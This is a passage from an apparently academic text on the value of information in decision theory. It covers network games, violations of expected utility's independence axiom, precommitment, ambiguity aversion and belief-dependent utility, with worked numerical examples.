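People may also differ in whom they want to coordinate with. In *Network Heterogeneity and Value of Information*, Murayama (2025) finds that public information lowers welfare in beauty contests on networks exactly when people's Katz–Bonacich centralities differ in specific ways. This centrality measures how strongly direct and indirect links tie a person to the rest of the network. Some people can be worse off just because their neighbours know what others know.

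### Information and the order of choices

Even someone with no rivals or trading partners may want to avoid free information if they do not maximise expected utility. Expected utility theory includes a condition called independence, which requires someone who prefers A to B to also prefer a given chance of A to the same chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same. Wakker (1988) argues in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information* that anyone who violates this condition will refuse information in some situation.

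Suppose a contest eliminates three out of four entrants by lot. Each remaining entrant chooses between $3,000 and a ticket with an 80% chance of $4,000. One entrant values a chance p of winning a prize at p/(2 − p) times the prize, which gives extra weight to certainty.

| When the entrant judges the options | $3,000 if not eliminated | Ticket if not eliminated |
|---|---|---|
| Before the draw | $429 | $444 |
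| After surviving the draw | $3,000 | $2,667 |

The entrant chooses the ticket if they must decide before hearing the result of the draw, but takes the $3,000 if they first hear that they have survived. Hearing the result therefore lowers the value of the contest, judged beforehand, from $444 to $429, and the entrant would pay up to about $16 not to hear it. An entrant who maximised expected utility would weight both options by the same one-in-four chance of surviving, so the draw could not change which they preferred.

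The same construction works for any violation. Someone may prefer A to B but prefer a one in four chance of B to a one in four chance of A. If they learn before choosing whether the chance has come up, they will pick A when it has. They therefore end up with a one in four chance of A, the gamble they liked less.

One reply is that the entrant should plan ahead. Before the draw, they can decide to take the ticket if they survive, and keep to this plan whatever they hear. The information can no longer hurt, because ignoring it is one of the available plans. Whitmeyer uses this approach for a cautious person who considers a range of priors and judges each plan by its worst case. If the person chooses a complete plan before the signal arrives, information is useful, and its value is again concave when they can choose the best signal of each size.

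Without such a plan, information can leave a cautious person worse off whatever they learn. Suppose they can either bet on a fair coin, winning $100 if it lands heads, or take a sure $40. The bet is worth $50, so they choose it. Now suppose that, before they choose, someone draws a ball from a box of red and blue balls in unknown proportions and reports whether the coin and ball "match", meaning heads with red or tails with blue. The chance of heads is then the share of red balls if they match, and the share of blue balls if they don't. Either share could be zero, and a cautious person decides by the worst case, so they take the $40 after either report. If they had planned to bet regardless of the report, they would still have the bet worth $50.

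Planning ahead removes the harm only if the person keeps to the plan when they no longer want to. An entrant who has survived the draw would have to take the ticket despite now preferring the $3,000. If they can't trust themselves to do this, refusing to hear the result is a sensible way to bind themselves. The harm then comes from their inability to commit, and the information only gives them a chance to change their mind.

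Wakker's argument also relies on how people treat gambles with several stages. Sobel (1989), in *Commentaries on "Nonexpected utility as aversion of information"*, notes that the argument concerns a setting in which a gamble over gambles is equivalent to a single gamble with the same overall odds. For example, a 25% chance of getting an 80% chance of winning is equivalent to a 20% chance of winning.

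*Preferences for One-Shot Resolution of Uncertainty and Allais-Type Behavior* (Dillenberger, 2010) cites experimental evidence that people are more averse to a risk when they see it resolve gradually. If the entrant applies the p/(2 − p) rule separately to each stage, a ticket is worth $444 when they learn everything at once but only $381 when they hear about the draw first. Planning to switch to the $3,000 after hearing about the draw raises the value only to $429, which is still less than $444. This entrant would therefore rather not hear about the draw until the end, whatever plans they can make.

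### When knowing itself hurts

In a chapter on modelling deliberate ignorance, Schooler, Szech and colleagues distinguish people who do not want to know something from people who do not want to use it. A student who learns that they have already passed a course may stop studying for an exam they wanted to do well in. The news would not harm a student with more self-control. Someone who hears a film's ending before seeing it enjoys it less, however disciplined they are.

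The theorem about a person deciding alone assumes that payoffs depend on the action and the state but not on the belief itself. Hope and dread break this assumption, so the value function V(p) may not be convex. For example, suppose someone with an even chance of having an incurable disease rates their life at 7 out of 10 while unsure. They would rate it at 10 if a test showed they were healthy and at 0 if it showed they were ill, an average of 5. A free test would therefore lower their average rating by 2 points, unless they could use the result to improve their life by more than that on average. Someone who finds the uncertainty harder to bear, and rates life at 4 while unsure, would gain a point on average from the same test even if they could do nothing with the result.
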